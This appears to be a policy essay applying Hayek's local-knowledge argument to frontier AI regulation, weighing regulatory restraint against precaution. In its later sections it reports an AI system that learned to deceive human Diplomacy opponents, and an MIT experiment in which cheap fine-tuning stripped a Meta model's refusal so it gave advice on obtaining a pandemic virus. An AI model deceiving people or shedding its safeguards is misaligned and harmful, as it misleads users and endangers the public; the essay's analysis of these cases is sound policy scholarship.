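# The local-knowledge argument against AI regulation when developers cannot predict their own systems

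## Hayek's argument and the conditions it depends on

The local-knowledge argument is an objection to central planning and, by extension, to some kinds of regulation. Its best-known author, the Austrian-British economist Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992), argued that planners fail because the knowledge they need exists only in fragments, held by many people who each know their own circumstances. Opponents of AI regulation apply the argument to legislators and agencies. They argue that officials should leave most decisions to AI companies, because the companies' engineers know their systems and officials do not.

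AI companies often learn what their most capable systems can do only after building them. Some people conclude that regulators, who know even less, should hold back. Others conclude that nobody should release such a system until there is evidence about it. Still others want rules designed for frequent revision, or licensed private regulators who compete for business. All of them owe something to Hayek, who made the local-knowledge argument in pieces between 1937 and 1974, mostly during a dispute about socialism.

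### The dispute over socialist planning

The dispute began with the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), he argued that a state that owned all the means of production could not tell whether it was using them well. If the state owns every mine, machine and railway, nobody trades them, so they have no market prices, and planners have no common unit in which to add up costs. Mises accepted that people could still swap cigars for cigarettes, and that planners might know which consumer goods people wanted most. But he thought the planners would have no way to choose among the many methods of producing those goods. His example was a proposed railway that would make some goods cheaper to transport but would take labour, iron, coal and machinery to build. A firm can compare the savings with the costs in money, but a planner who has only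 hours of labour and tonnes of material has no common unit for comparing them.

Mises saw two limits to this argument. An economy that never changed could do without calculation, because planners could keep repeating what had worked. Calculation in money also leaves out things that nobody trades. Someone working out whether a waterworks would be profitable cannot include the beauty of the waterfall it would spoil, except through the income lost if tourists stop coming. This did not trouble Mises much, because he thought people could weigh such things directly once they knew how highly they valued them. Spoiling the waterfall is an early example of what economists now call an externality, a harm or benefit to people other than those who made the decision.

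The most influential reply came from the Polish economist Oskar Lange in 1936 and 1937. Econlib's *Oskar Ryszard Lange* describes his "market socialism" as a system in which the government would own the major industries and a central planning board would adjust prices until supply and demand balanced. Managers of state enterprises would have to act like private ones, keeping costs down and increasing production until one more unit cost as much as it sold for. The board would not need to know why anything was scarce. Robert Heilbroner, an American economist who was a student at the time, remembered the rule as watching warehouses and cutting the price if stocks piled up or raising it if they ran down. *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024) quotes his recollection that Lange seemed to have won, and his 1990 verdict that Mises had been right after all. It also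 describes how the question has reopened. Duncan Foley, an economist at the New School in New York, argued in 2020 that Mises had not accounted for electronic computers, which can handle problems of this size.

Faster computers are a better answer to Mises than to Hayek, because a computer that can solve the equations still needs somebody to supply the numbers. By *Socialist Calculation* (1940), his reply to the market socialists, Hayek regarded two older proposals as finished: planning in physical units such as energy, and having the planning authority calculate all values itself. In response to Lange, he asked who would check the managers' figures and what would motivate managers to get them right. He granted that trial and error could approach the right prices if conditions stayed roughly constant for long periods, but conditions change daily.

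### Dispersed knowledge

Hayek was already asking where those numbers come from before his exchange with Lange was over. Economists start their models from "data", which is Latin for "things given", and Hayek (1937) asked in *Economics and knowledge* to whom they were given. The economist who builds a model may know facts that the people in it do not, and different people know different facts. Hayek therefore redefined equilibrium as a state in which everyone's plans fit together. In equilibrium, for example, brickmakers and plumbers are preparing materials for the same number of houses that buyers are saving up for. The claim that an economy tends towards this state then means that people's expectations become more correct over time. Hayek believed that they do, but admitted that economists were "pretty much in the dark" about the conditions under which this happens and about how people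 learn. He called this the problem of the division of knowledge and thought it at least as important as the division of labour.

In the 1937 paper, Hayek also makes a point about error that bears on who should have the right to decide. People correct only the mistakes that they discover by carrying out their own plans. A brickmaker who overestimates demand finds out from the unsold bricks. But if the kiln smoke is making people ill two valleys away, the brickmaker may not learn this for years, because making and selling bricks doesn't depend on knowing it. This example is added here to illustrate Hayek's principle. He accepted that a society might settle into a stable pattern only because some people had no chance of learning facts that would have changed their plans.

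In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek thought planners would miss knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". Someone may know of an idle machine, or of surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supply. A shipper makes a living by filling the half-empty holds of tramp steamers. These facts are useful, but few people know them and they soon go out of date. Statistics cannot convey them to a central authority, because statisticians calculate totals by ignoring differences of place and quality, and the decision may depend on those differences. Planners would therefore have to find a way to leave the decision to the "man on the spot".

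That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek argued that prices convey it. Suppose that a new use for tin appears somewhere in the world, or that a source of supply disappears. The price of tin rises, and its users cut back without needing to know which of the two happened. Some switch to other materials, which makes those scarcer in turn, and the adjustment spreads to the substitutes for the substitutes and to everything made of tin. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, though perhaps only a handful know the cause. Hayek compared the producer watching prices to an engineer watching a few dials. He acknowledged that the adjustment is imperfect and works less well as prices become more rigid.

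Hayek compared two ways of coordinating people's plans. Individuals can send what they know to a central authority, or they can receive enough information about everyone else to fit their own plans in. He thought the second required communicating far less information, but not equally so for every kind of knowledge. For scientific knowledge, by which he meant knowledge of general rules, he allowed that a body of well-chosen experts might be in the best position to command all that is available, though somebody would still have to choose them. How well his argument applies to AI regulation therefore depends a good deal on whether facts about an AI system are more like local facts, such as which ship is sailing half-empty, or more like facts of engineering.

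Other knowledge is hard to transmit because it is tacit, meaning that a person can act on it but cannot fully put it into words or figures. The term comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, and most of Hayek's examples from 1945 do not fit it. The owner of an idle machine could report it in one sentence, but there are millions of such facts, and reports of them are soon out of date. Hayek came closer to tacit knowledge in a 1968 lecture, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (English translation 2002). He observed that people could not recite most of their skills in detail or report them to a government agency, and that these skills consist largely of an ability to notice certain conditions when they arise. The difference matters for regulation because a legal duty to report can bring out facts that people had no reason to mention, but not skills that they cannot fully describe.

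### Undiscovered knowledge

Hayek's 1968 lecture was mainly about knowledge that nobody has yet. He argued that market competition, like a race or an examination, would be pointless if everyone knew the winner in advance. Firms find out by trying which goods people want and who can make them most cheaply, whereas most economic theory assumed that they already knew. He defined competition as a procedure for discovering facts that would otherwise remain unknown "or at least would not be used". This definition combines two different problems. Somebody may already know a fact that isn't being used, but if nobody knows it, no arrangement for collecting or decentralising existing knowledge will produce it.

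In Hayek's account, competition discovers facts through disappointed expectations. Firms act on their expectations, many of which prove wrong, and losses push the firms to change course. Hayek likened this process to negative feedback in engineering and biology. He acknowledged that nobody can measure how well competition discovers facts in the cases that matter, because they would have to know the facts already. One can only compare societies that rely on competition with societies that do not, and Hayek thought that the history of civilisation settled that comparison. Perhaps it does, but we can infer little from such broad evidence about how competition will handle one particular technology.

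Hayek's Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), gives a reason why even people with a good theory cannot predict some outcomes. Markets show "organized complexity", meaning that the result depends on how the parts connect as well as on what the parts are like and how common each kind is. Averages therefore cannot replace information about each part. Hayek's example was a ball game between equally skilled players. Someone who knew the state of each player's attention, muscles and heart at every moment could probably predict the result. A spectator doesn't have that information but can still tell which game the players are playing and what sort of moves to expect. Hayek called this a pattern prediction. Events could refute it, but it does not extend to particular events. He concluded that policymakers should act more like gardeners, who provide the conditions for growth, than like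 craftsmen, who shape the result, which left room for some regulation of a general kind.

The two problems support freedom for different reasons. When knowledge is dispersed, the person on the spot knows something that the official does not, and a decision by the official would waste it. When knowledge is undiscovered, neither of them has it, so the case for freedom rests on experiment. Many people trying different things will probably find more than one authority trying one thing, and Hayek warned that discovery fails where a majority can stop the few from trying. But this second argument depends on how much harm a failed experiment does and who bears it. The failures Hayek discussed were mostly commercial, such as an undercut producer or a trade whose wages fall. *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013) also separates the use of dispersed knowledge from the creation of new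 knowledge through innovation, and concludes that competition in innovation is ambiguous because its consequences are inherently unpredictable.

### Conditions for leaving a decision to the person on the spot

Hayek never listed the conditions under which dispersed knowledge is a reason to leave a decision to the person closest to it. The list below reconstructs them from his texts and, to a lesser extent, those of his contemporaries.

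1. The person on the spot has the knowledge that the decision requires. Being nearby is not enough.
2. That person cannot pass the knowledge on cheaply, because it is tacit, or because it is too detailed or too short-lived to be worth reporting.
3. That person bears the result of the decision, good or bad, or at least most of it.
4. Corrective signals, such as prices, losses or complaints, reach that person while there is still time to change course.

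A manufacturer who uses tin meets all four conditions. They know which products could be made with less of it, could hardly explain this to a ministry for every product every week, lose money on any misjudgement, and see price changes at once.

The third condition owes more to Frank Knight, an American economist and a founder of the Chicago school, than to Hayek. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) wrote that modern society rests on the theory that people predict the future better when the results fall on themselves, and added in parentheses that there was some doubt about the facts. He also gave a counterexample to the idea that the nearest person always knows best. Producers predict the wants of a large group of consumers more accurately than each consumer predicts their own, because individual vagaries cancel out across the group. Someone who sees many cases from a distance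 can therefore know things that nobody inside a single case knows.

The third condition fails in Mises's waterfall example, and both the third and fourth fail in the example of the unnoticed kiln smoke. Such failures remove one reason for deferring to the person on the spot, though other reasons may remain. They do not show that an official would decide better, since the official may also lack the knowledge and may bear even fewer of the consequences.

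### How developers build and test a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The developer first trains the network on enormous quantities of text, and often images and other material, to predict what comes next in each sequence. An algorithm compares each prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After a great many repetitions, the model can continue almost any text. The developer then trains it further on examples of good answers, responses that people or other models have rated, and tasks such as programming problems whose solutions a computer can check.

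A model developer chooses the data, the size of the network, the computing power and the training objective, and then has to find out what the trained model can do. No one designs the model's abilities in advance the way an engineer designs a bridge to carry a given load. Scaling laws, which are fitted formulas relating performance to size, data or computing power, can forecast a model's average prediction error from smaller training runs. Performance on downstream tasks, meaning concrete jobs such as answering exam questions or finding a flaw in a program, is harder to forecast, though researchers disagree about how much harder. Some abilities, called emergent capabilities, appear without anyone having specifically trained for them or forecast them from smaller models.

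Developers therefore rely on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a trained model can do or tends to do. Some are sets of questions with known answers. In others, the model gets tools and a long task, or specialists try to extract dangerous help from it. Success shows that the model has an ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a better prompt, better tools or more time may bring out something the test missed. After testing and adding safeguards, the developer may release the model to a small group first and then to the public through an app or a programming interface, which lets the developer watch for misuse and withdraw access. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download and cannot take them back. In both cases, users soon use the model in ways that no test covered.

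AI developers can often make what Hayek called pattern predictions, forecasting the general curve of improvement but missing the particular ability. But their ignorance has a different source. Hayek thought the difficulty lay in collecting the particular facts, and that once someone had them, a modern computer could easily derive the prediction. An AI developer already has the facts about the network itself, because it controls the files that contain every weight. It lacks a reliable way to determine the model's behaviour from the weights without running the model, and nobody can run it on every input in every setting. Much of what matters about a new model is therefore undiscovered knowledge, and on those questions the developer does not meet the first condition.

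On other questions, the developer does have local knowledge. It knows what went into the training data, which training runs failed and what its unpublished tests found, and its engineers may have a sense of when a model is behaving oddly that would be hard to write down. A hospital or law firm using the model also learns about its own work in the way Hayek described. Evaluation results are different, because once someone establishes that a given set of weights can do something, the finding remains true of those weights and can be reported to people elsewhere. In that respect it resembles scientific knowledge, for which Hayek was prepared to trust a body of experts.

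### Knightian uncertainty

A developer or an official who does not know what a model will do might still know the odds. Knight used this possibility to distinguish risk from uncertainty. In cases of risk, people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation or from past statistics. A fire insurer cannot predict which house will burn, but knows roughly how many in a hundred thousand will, and can set a premium. Uncertainty applies when nobody can assemble such a group, usually because the situation is close to unique. Economists now call this Knightian uncertainty, and they use the term both when the probabilities are impossible to estimate and when the possible outcomes are themselves unknown. Knight discussed the second case only briefly, as events so revolutionary and unexpected that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgement.

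People in this position still put numbers on their opinions. Knight thought they treat an estimate of their own confidence like any other probability and act on it. The number may be sincere and even useful, but it is not based on a record of similar cases. He also did not regard the boundary between risk and uncertainty as sharp, because even true uncertainties show some regularity when grouped by almost any common feature.

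Frontier models involve both risk and uncertainty in Knight's sense. A company whose model answers millions of questions a day can sample the answers and count the errors, so the chance of an error is a risk. For the worst misuse of a model more capable than any before it, there may be no earlier cases, and cases from weaker models may mislead because those models lack the ability that makes the misuse possible. Knight named several ways of coping with uncertainty: pooling many cases, leaving the uncertainty to people who specialise in bearing it, spreading the losses widely, improving prediction and control, and steering activity away from the areas where uncertainty is greatest.

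## The case for restraint: regulators know too little to write good rules

Insurers, investors and governments can each help cope with uncertainty in the ways Knight described. A number of American legal scholars and free-market think tanks want governments to do as little of this as possible for AI, because they believe officials know too little to write good rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (Gregory Dickinson, 2026) gives a full version of this view. Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, thinks it is more important to keep laws from hindering future technology than to keep them from becoming outdated. He describes a cycle in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then pass laws about it, and he traces this cycle from the printing press through elevators and comic books to chatbots.

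### What a lawmaker would need to know

Dickinson begins with what a legislature would have to know to write a rule that leaves people better off overall. His example is a law on self-driving cars. Legislators would need scientific information about what cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) can detect, and about the software that acts on that data. They would also need to know the circumstances and preferences of the people affected, such as how drivers in different towns treat traffic rules, how much risk each person will accept for convenience, and which roads need repair.

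Dickinson thinks a government could in theory collect the scientific information, although it would depend on the industry for much of it. But it could never collect the knowledge of circumstances, because some of that knowledge is tacit and some does not exist until a person has to choose. The right amount of fire insurance for a house depends on how the house is built, how quickly the local fire brigade arrives and how much the owner worries. Neither Dickinson nor anyone else knew what he would want until he bought a new home and had to pick a policy. More data and better AI are of limited help to a legislature when the preferences it needs to know have not yet formed.

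Legislators therefore have to guess, and a statute makes their guesses binding. "Error becomes law," as Dickinson puts it. He gives the example of alcohol. After a century of study, one recent official review in the United States found that a single drink a day raises the risk of liver cirrhosis and various cancers, while another linked moderate drinking to more breast cancer but fewer deaths overall. If experts cannot settle the effects of alcohol, Dickinson sees little hope of wise laws on generative AI. The harm from a wrong rule is also hard to measure, because it includes the loss of things people would otherwise have made. A ban on deepfakes in election advertising, for example, may spare some voters a lie but also deter a parody that would have changed other voters' minds.

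Dickinson would instead rely on the general rules of fraud, contract and negligence, which apply to everybody and mention no particular technology. An online shop that shows a fake countdown timer to hurry its customers is practising an old kind of deception, which the law of fraud and the Federal Trade Commission's power over "unfair or deceptive" practices already cover. Courts can extend such principles one dispute at a time, so legislatures don't have to anticipate every invention. He takes a similar view of liability for harm done by AI systems.

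This argument is most convincing where a rule must weigh many people's preferences against each other, as with targeted advertising or the design of an app. It is weaker for rules against a single serious harm. Every American state bans drunk driving, even though officials still cannot say whether a glass of wine a day is good for people, and legislatures did not need to know drivers' preferences to pass those bans. The people with circumstantial knowledge in Dickinson's examples are also mostly drivers, homeowners and customers. Whether a model can help somebody make a biological weapon is closer to the scientific questions that Dickinson says a government could in principle answer.

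Some knowledge of local circumstances does reach officials. American agencies generally have to publish proposed rules and invite comments. A post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, describes this procedure as partly an answer to Hayek's problem, since the people affected can send in information that no agency could gather by itself. But according to the post, even an agency with all the existing information could not write the best possible rule, partly because it would not know how the market will adapt.

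### When developers do not know either

AI companies lack much of the relevant knowledge themselves, as some defenders of restraint admit. Bronwyn Howell, who studies regulation at Victoria University of Wellington and the American Enterprise Institute, is one of them. In *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, Howell (2024) starts from the usual problem that a regulated company knows more about its business than its regulator does, then adds that even the insiders "are still learning about the capabilities" of what they are building.

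Howell calls this Knightian uncertainty and thinks both the European Union's AI Act and the White House's 2023 executive order on AI overlooked it. She counted 767 uses of "risk" in the Act and 101 in the order. The order never mentions uncertainty, and the Act mentions only legal uncertainty. Both assume that companies can identify the risks of their systems and plan how to manage them. If Howell is right that companies often cannot, some of the paperwork these rules require will contain guesses.

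In *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024), James Pethokoukis, who was interviewing Howell, suggested that people who run AI companies are no better placed than anyone else to say what harms a future system might cause. Howell agreed and thought they might even be worse placed, because engineers can become so specialised that they lose sight of the settings in which people will use their product.

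After this concession, the argument is about knowledge that nobody has yet, rather than knowledge dispersed among many people, so the case for restraint has to rest on the value of experiment. Howell asks how anyone can learn about the risks without releasing the technology and seeing how it develops. She thinks rules written beforehand tend to fit the previous technology. Her example is the old requirement that a man with a flag walk in front of a motor car. The rule addressed the danger of runaway horses, although a car was easier to control than a horse. Pedestrians also learned to watch the flag, so they were unprepared for fast cars once the flag was gone.

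Jeffrey Depp, a lawyer at the Committee for Justice in Washington, makes the same argument. In *Only Markets Can Regulate AI* (2026), he accepts that AI's most important capabilities, and even its dangers, often stay unknown until people use it, and concludes that fixed rules would prevent the discovery needed to understand them. In a second essay, *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance* (2026), which the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) promotes on its website, he complains that Washington and the states are arguing over who should regulate AI before asking whether either of them can. He argues that neither can, because officials do not know what AI should become and, even if they did, politics would steadily expand limited oversight into control. According to his organisation's summary, Depp regards ignorance as a permanent feature of innovation that better data will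 not remove, but does not want AI to exist in a "regulatory vacuum".

Depp expects the market to provide much of the discipline, since companies that disappoint their customers on reliability or safety lose them to competitors. This works best for harms that customers notice. A lawyer whose chatbot invents court cases can switch to another one, but the victim of a cyberattack that a stranger planned with the same chatbot was never a customer and can't punish the company by leaving. Howell is more open about this problem and suggests that society should perhaps carry some of the risk alongside developers, because everyone will share in the benefits. That may be a fair bargain, but it gives up one of the conditions for deferring to the person on the spot, which is that whoever makes the decision bears most of the consequences.

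Howell argues that the risk is small by comparing Stanford University's count of 123 harmful AI incidents in 2023 with the enormous number of times people used AI that year. The count includes only recorded incidents, and it is a poor guide to very rare, very large harms and to what later models can do.

### Networks that nobody designed

Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, gives a reason to expect that some of the developers' ignorance will last. His *On AI "Black Boxes"* (2024) describes neural networks as emergent orders, or organised systems without an organiser, a concept he first met in Hayek's work on markets. Training finds whatever weights happen to work. Because the world contains more separate pieces of information than a network has places to store them, training compresses the information, and a single neuron ends up responding to several different concepts.

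By 2024, researchers had used a second kind of network, called a sparse autoencoder, to pick out tens of millions of concepts inside leading models, more than Ball had expected. He still doubts that anyone will explain everything a network does. His main reason is computational irreducibility, an idea from the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram. In some systems, even someone who knows every rule and starting value has to carry out all the steps to find out what happens. If large networks are like this, developers will always have to run a model to find out what it does.

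Ball concludes that rules demanding a perfect explanation of a network's behaviour will probably age badly. He also sees a deeper lesson for policymakers in the fact that people can measure everything inside a network and still not fully understand it. The first conclusion seems right, but it does not extend to rules about testing. People can check whether a system does something dangerous without being able to explain it, just as doctors tested and prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

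The comparison with markets has limits as well. Prices reflect what millions of people know and want, and their losses help correct the market's mistakes. Training adjusts a network towards an objective that one company chose, and that company can retrain the network, restrict access to it or, if it has kept the weights to itself, switch it off. We therefore can't assume that a network's abilities will serve people as well as a market does just because nobody designed them. Ball supports some oversight and has proposed a system of private regulators.

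### The value of waiting

If people learn about AI mainly through experiment, the timing of rules matters. In comments to the White House science office in 2025, ICLE recommended what it called strategic forbearance. Agencies would apply existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety, watch what happens, and write special rules for AI only once they have evidence to base them on. The economic idea behind this is option value, the value of keeping a choice open until better information arrives.

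An example with invented figures shows how this works. Suppose there is an even chance that a technology is dangerous, that a dangerous one would do 30 units of damage, and that a permanent rule would prevent all of it at a cost of 10 units in lost innovation. Adopting the rule now saves 15 units on average and costs 10, for an expected gain of 5. Suppose also that a year's experience would reveal whether the technology is dangerous, and that a government that waited would adopt the rule only if it was. If the technology is dangerous, waiting gains 20 units minus the damage done during the year. If it is safe, waiting gains and loses nothing. The expected gain from waiting is therefore 10 units minus half of that year's damage, which is more than 5 only if a dangerous technology does less than 10 units of damage in the first year.

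Waiting is better in this example largely because the rule is permanent. If the government could repeal it after a year, the choice would depend on whether a year of an unnecessary rule would do more harm than a year of a dangerous technology. ICLE argues that real rules are hard to get rid of because a bad regulation keeps the force of law without facing anything like a market test, in which customers abandon bad products.

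ICLE's precedent is commercial spaceflight. In 2004, Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from regulating the safety of people aboard private spacecraft unless a serious incident occurred. It has extended the restriction several times, and in 2024 it moved the end date to January 2028. Operators had to tell passengers about the risks in writing and obtain their consent. ICLE credits this policy with helping the industry grow to the point where it has reusable rockets, and with giving the FAA enough flight data to write better rules. However, the FAA could still license launches and enforce safety standards for the general public. A similar arrangement for AI would let companies experiment with customers who understand the risks, but it would also support early rules about harm to everyone else.

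### From planning to regulation

Hayek's main target was planners who would decide what a whole economy should produce. He took a different view of regulators who require guards on machines. Their job is much smaller, and they need to know about one hazard and the cost of preventing it.

In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek accepted that a free society could have general rules about methods of production if they applied to everyone in the trade. A government could ban phosphorus matches to protect health, for example, or allow them only with certain precautions. He thought people should judge such a measure by comparing its whole cost with the gain, and that no general principle could settle the matter. He even accepted licences for selling poisons and firearms, so long as anyone with the required qualifications had a right to a licence and could enforce that right in an independent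 court. But he ruled out on principle giving officials discretion over who may produce what, in what quantity and at what price.

Hayek still expected safety rules to be wise only in exceptional cases, because they always limit experiment and nobody, he thought, could fully measure what is lost when they prevent new developments. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he had already argued for leaving room for "unforeseeable free growth", even where compulsion seems, on present knowledge, to bring only advantages. Defenders of restraint can fairly claim his support for a strong presumption against new rules, but not for the view that the knowledge problem rules them out.

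Hayek was less definite about harms to third parties. He accepted that landowners should not have unlimited power over their land, because its use often affects the neighbours. But he also noted that Arthur Pigou, the economist best known for drawing attention to gaps between private and social costs, had admitted that governments seldom know enough to correct them usefully. Elsewhere in *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek wrote that communal action "should undoubtedly be taken" where it can mitigate disasters that individuals can neither guard against nor provide for. He was discussing help for victims of floods and earthquakes, so the remark is weak support for regulating a technology in advance.

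A law requiring every large developer to run a published set of tests would be the sort of general rule that Hayek accepted in principle. Pre-release approval, which keeps a model off the market until a public authority permits it, is harder to classify. It resembles his example of a licence to sell poisons if the law states the conditions in advance and any developer who meets them is entitled to permission. But legislators can't state the conditions without knowing roughly what the dangers are, and some of a frontier model's dangers may be undiscovered. Officials would then want to judge each model individually, which is close to the discretion that Hayek wanted to exclude. Developers' ignorance therefore makes it harder to regulate in the way he approved of, even for a government that accepts his distinction. He had fewer worries about government services that help people acquire reliable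 knowledge, such as statistics and standards of measurement. A public laboratory that tested models and published the results might well count as such a service.

Hayek also saw good reasons for letting local authorities make some general rules. ICLE, by contrast, wants Congress to override state laws on how companies design and train AI models. It argues that a company cannot train a different model for each state, so one strict state may end up setting the rule for the whole country. That is a real difficulty, but a single national policy would remove the chance to compare states' rules and see which work, and the argument from experiment seems to favour such comparisons.

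The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023), writing for Project Syndicate, disputes the use of Hayek against regulation in general. He reads Hayek as defending decentralisation in general. He is unpersuaded that AI could now make central planning work, partly because giving one authority so much power would be dangerous even if its calculations were correct. He mainly argues that markets may no longer keep the use of information decentralised. When he wrote, he saw Google and Microsoft leading the development of AI, and he thought it easy to imagine a large share of humanity getting its information from the same model. He concluded that governments may need to embrace regulation to keep knowledge and power dispersed.

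There are more leading companies now, but they are still few, and a decision about a widely used model affects many people whoever makes it. Acemoglu gives a good reason to doubt that leaving AI companies alone amounts to decentralisation. He does not show that regulators know how to decentralise the industry, and defenders of restraint reply that regulation tends to concentrate an industry further.

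### Capture and outdated rules

Their reply starts with regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to dominate the officials meant to oversee it. Dickinson quotes the economist George Stigler, who formalised the theory in 1971 and held that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". A large company has a lot at stake in a new law and will follow every draft, while each voter has little reason to read one. AI makes the problem worse because the government is short of specialists and has to ask the companies to explain their technology. The companies can then recommend rules that match what they already do and that smaller competitors would struggle to follow.

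Dickinson's main example is California's 2018 privacy law. Legislators rushed it through to head off a privacy ballot initiative funded by Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer. They relied partly on language from lobbyists and industry insiders, which softened the requirements. In its own assessment, the state warned that small firms were likely to bear a disproportionate share of the costs. Dickinson also cites a Mississippi law that requires social media platforms to verify their users' ages. Bluesky, a small network, withdrew from the state, and Mastodon, also small, said it lacked the means to comply.

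These cases are good evidence that compliance costs can favour large companies. They are weaker evidence for restraint, because the industry in California obtained a softer law, and companies that can soften a law can also lobby to have none. Fear of capture is a reason to distrust whatever the largest companies ask for, including freedom from regulation. It is also in some tension with Howell's point about insiders. Companies gain influence over officials by knowing more than the officials do, and this advantage is smaller on questions that the companies cannot answer either, though they still know far more about their own costs, customers and unpublished tests.

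The other part of the reply concerns outdated rules. Changing a regulation takes so many procedures that American agencies often avoid trying, a problem legal scholars call ossification. Dickinson adds that agencies then turn to guidance documents and informal enforcement, which are less open to public scrutiny. ICLE gives the example of federal car safety standards, which assume a human driver; one requires foot-operated brakes. In January 2018, General Motors asked for exemptions for a self-driving car. The road safety agency reviewed the request for 15 months before inviting public comment, and the company withdrew it in 2020 without a decision.

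Delays like this are a stronger objection to detailed rules that stay in force until somebody changes them than to rules that expire unless renewed. ICLE itself recommends expiry dates and compulsory periodic reviews for any future AI regulation. Dickinson prefers law that seldom needs revising, and thinks legal changes in response to new technology should be "rare, modest, and general".

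## The case for precaution: if nobody knows, release should wait for evidence

Advocates of precaution and defenders of regulatory restraint can both accept that nobody can reliably predict what a new frontier model will do. Advocates of precaution think the company should have to produce evidence before it releases a model, while defenders of restraint think the government should have to produce evidence before it makes a rule.

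### Who should carry the burden of proof

Hayek's reasoning can support precaution. He would leave the use of tin to the manufacturer because the manufacturer knows things that a ministry doesn't and loses money when it makes mistakes. A developer that cannot say whether its model would help somebody attack a hospital's computers lacks that knowledge, and the harm would fall on patients rather than on the developer. The developer therefore has no better claim to decide this question than anyone else, and the people at risk can reasonably ask for evidence before it releases the model.

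Officials may be no better than developers at predicting what a model will do. To argue from this shared ignorance that release must wait, advocates of precaution have to show that mistakenly releasing a dangerous model is worse than mistakenly holding back a safe one. They also have to show that waiting would produce useful evidence, because otherwise the wait would never end.

Noam Kolt, a legal scholar at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argues in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024) that AI could cause very large harms that developers would not pay for. "Black swan" is the writer Nassim Taleb's term for an event that is hard to predict, has extreme effects and is easy to explain afterwards, such as the 2008 financial crisis. Kolt expects AI to cause such events because its abilities keep surprising the people who build it. One system trained to play the strategy game Diplomacy, for example,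 unexpectedly learned to deceive its human opponents. Existing models may also have dangerous abilities that no test has revealed.

Kolt gives two reasons why the market will not solve this problem. Leading companies are under pressure to outperform each other whatever the social consequences, and they are unlikely to pay for harm that spreads across a whole society. Kolt thinks AI developers treat safety as an afterthought, whereas civil engineers treat it as part of building a bridge, so nobody has to ask them for a "safe bridge".

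Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people began posting its answers on Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers help each other. The answers looked reliable but were often wrong, and the forum banned them because it could not check so many. Kolt uses this case as an early warning, and the burden did fall on an organisation that had no say in the release. But Stack Overflow also noticed the problem and dealt with it on the spot, much as Hayek would have hoped. Kolt is more worried about harms that no single organisation can notice or stop, such as chatbots subtly changing the values of millions of people. Such harms are possible but have not been recorded, and we cannot infer how likely they are from the fact that unprecedented disasters happen.

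Kolt argues that regulators should try to anticipate large-scale harm, use several unrelated methods in case one fails, choose methods that work at scale, and keep trying new ones. Kolt also wants them to give extra weight to the worst outcomes when they compare costs and benefits. These proposals do not include a ban.

### Acting on incomplete evidence

The argument about timing comes from *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, by Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025). They describe AI as a complex system, meaning one with many interacting parts whose overall behaviour is hard to work out even for someone who knows the parts. They write that neither technologists nor policymakers can reliably predict what AI systems will be able to do. They criticise the EU's AI Act for defining systemic risk as "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm, which leaves out most of what worries them.

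Hayek said much the same about the complexity of markets but concluded that planners should hold back, whereas Kolt and colleagues conclude that regulators should be ready to act early. Hayek feared that officials would disrupt an order that mostly worked, while they fear failures that spread from one system to another. For instance, a power cut can take down internet connections, and losing those can cause more power cuts.

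When harm spreads like this, the case for intervening may weaken as the evidence improves. Closing borders does the most good at the start of a pandemic, when people know least about the disease, and much less once the disease is widespread. Kolt and colleagues therefore want regulators to act on less evidence than they would like. If red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, finds signs of a dangerous ability, regulators might tighten safety standards based on the interim results.

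Kolt and colleagues use the same reasoning to defend the precautionary principle. This legal doctrine lets regulators act before an activity is proven harmful, and often requires those who want to pursue the activity to show first that it is safe. Critics say it fails a cost-benefit test because it gives up the gains from new technology. Kolt and colleagues reply that when harm spreads quickly, the harm from delay multiplies, while the burden of acting early often just adds up. If the number of systems affected by a flaw doubles every day, it grows about a thousandfold in ten days, while ten days of an unnecessary safeguard impose only about ten times the burden of one day.

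The reply works only for harms that spread this way. Kolt and colleagues don't show that AI failures multiply like infections, and they leave particular settings to later research. They also accept that a system with few connections to others probably carries less risk, so their reasoning supports more caution about an AI agent running part of a power grid than about one that drafts letters. The benefits of a technology can multiply too, when one invention makes the next possible. Defenders of regulatory restraint could therefore use the same arithmetic to argue that even a short delay would forfeit large benefits.

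Some releases also cannot be reversed. Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, describe an experiment in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked a Meta model for help obtaining the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic. The model refused, as Meta had intended. The researchers then spent about $200 on further training, and the altered model gave them step-by-step advice. Meta had spent an estimated $5 million training the original. Arbel and colleagues point out that instructions are not the hardest part of making a biological weapon. But once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot recall them to fix problems it discovers later. That is a good reason to test such models more thoroughly before release than models the company can still withdraw.

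Arbel and colleagues conclude that the law should regulate AI as a technology, including its research and development, and not only particular uses. They deny that this is a Luddite position. In their view, nobody can know the benefits or the costs with certainty yet, and without guardrails most people may never see the benefits.

### Proposals to halt or license development

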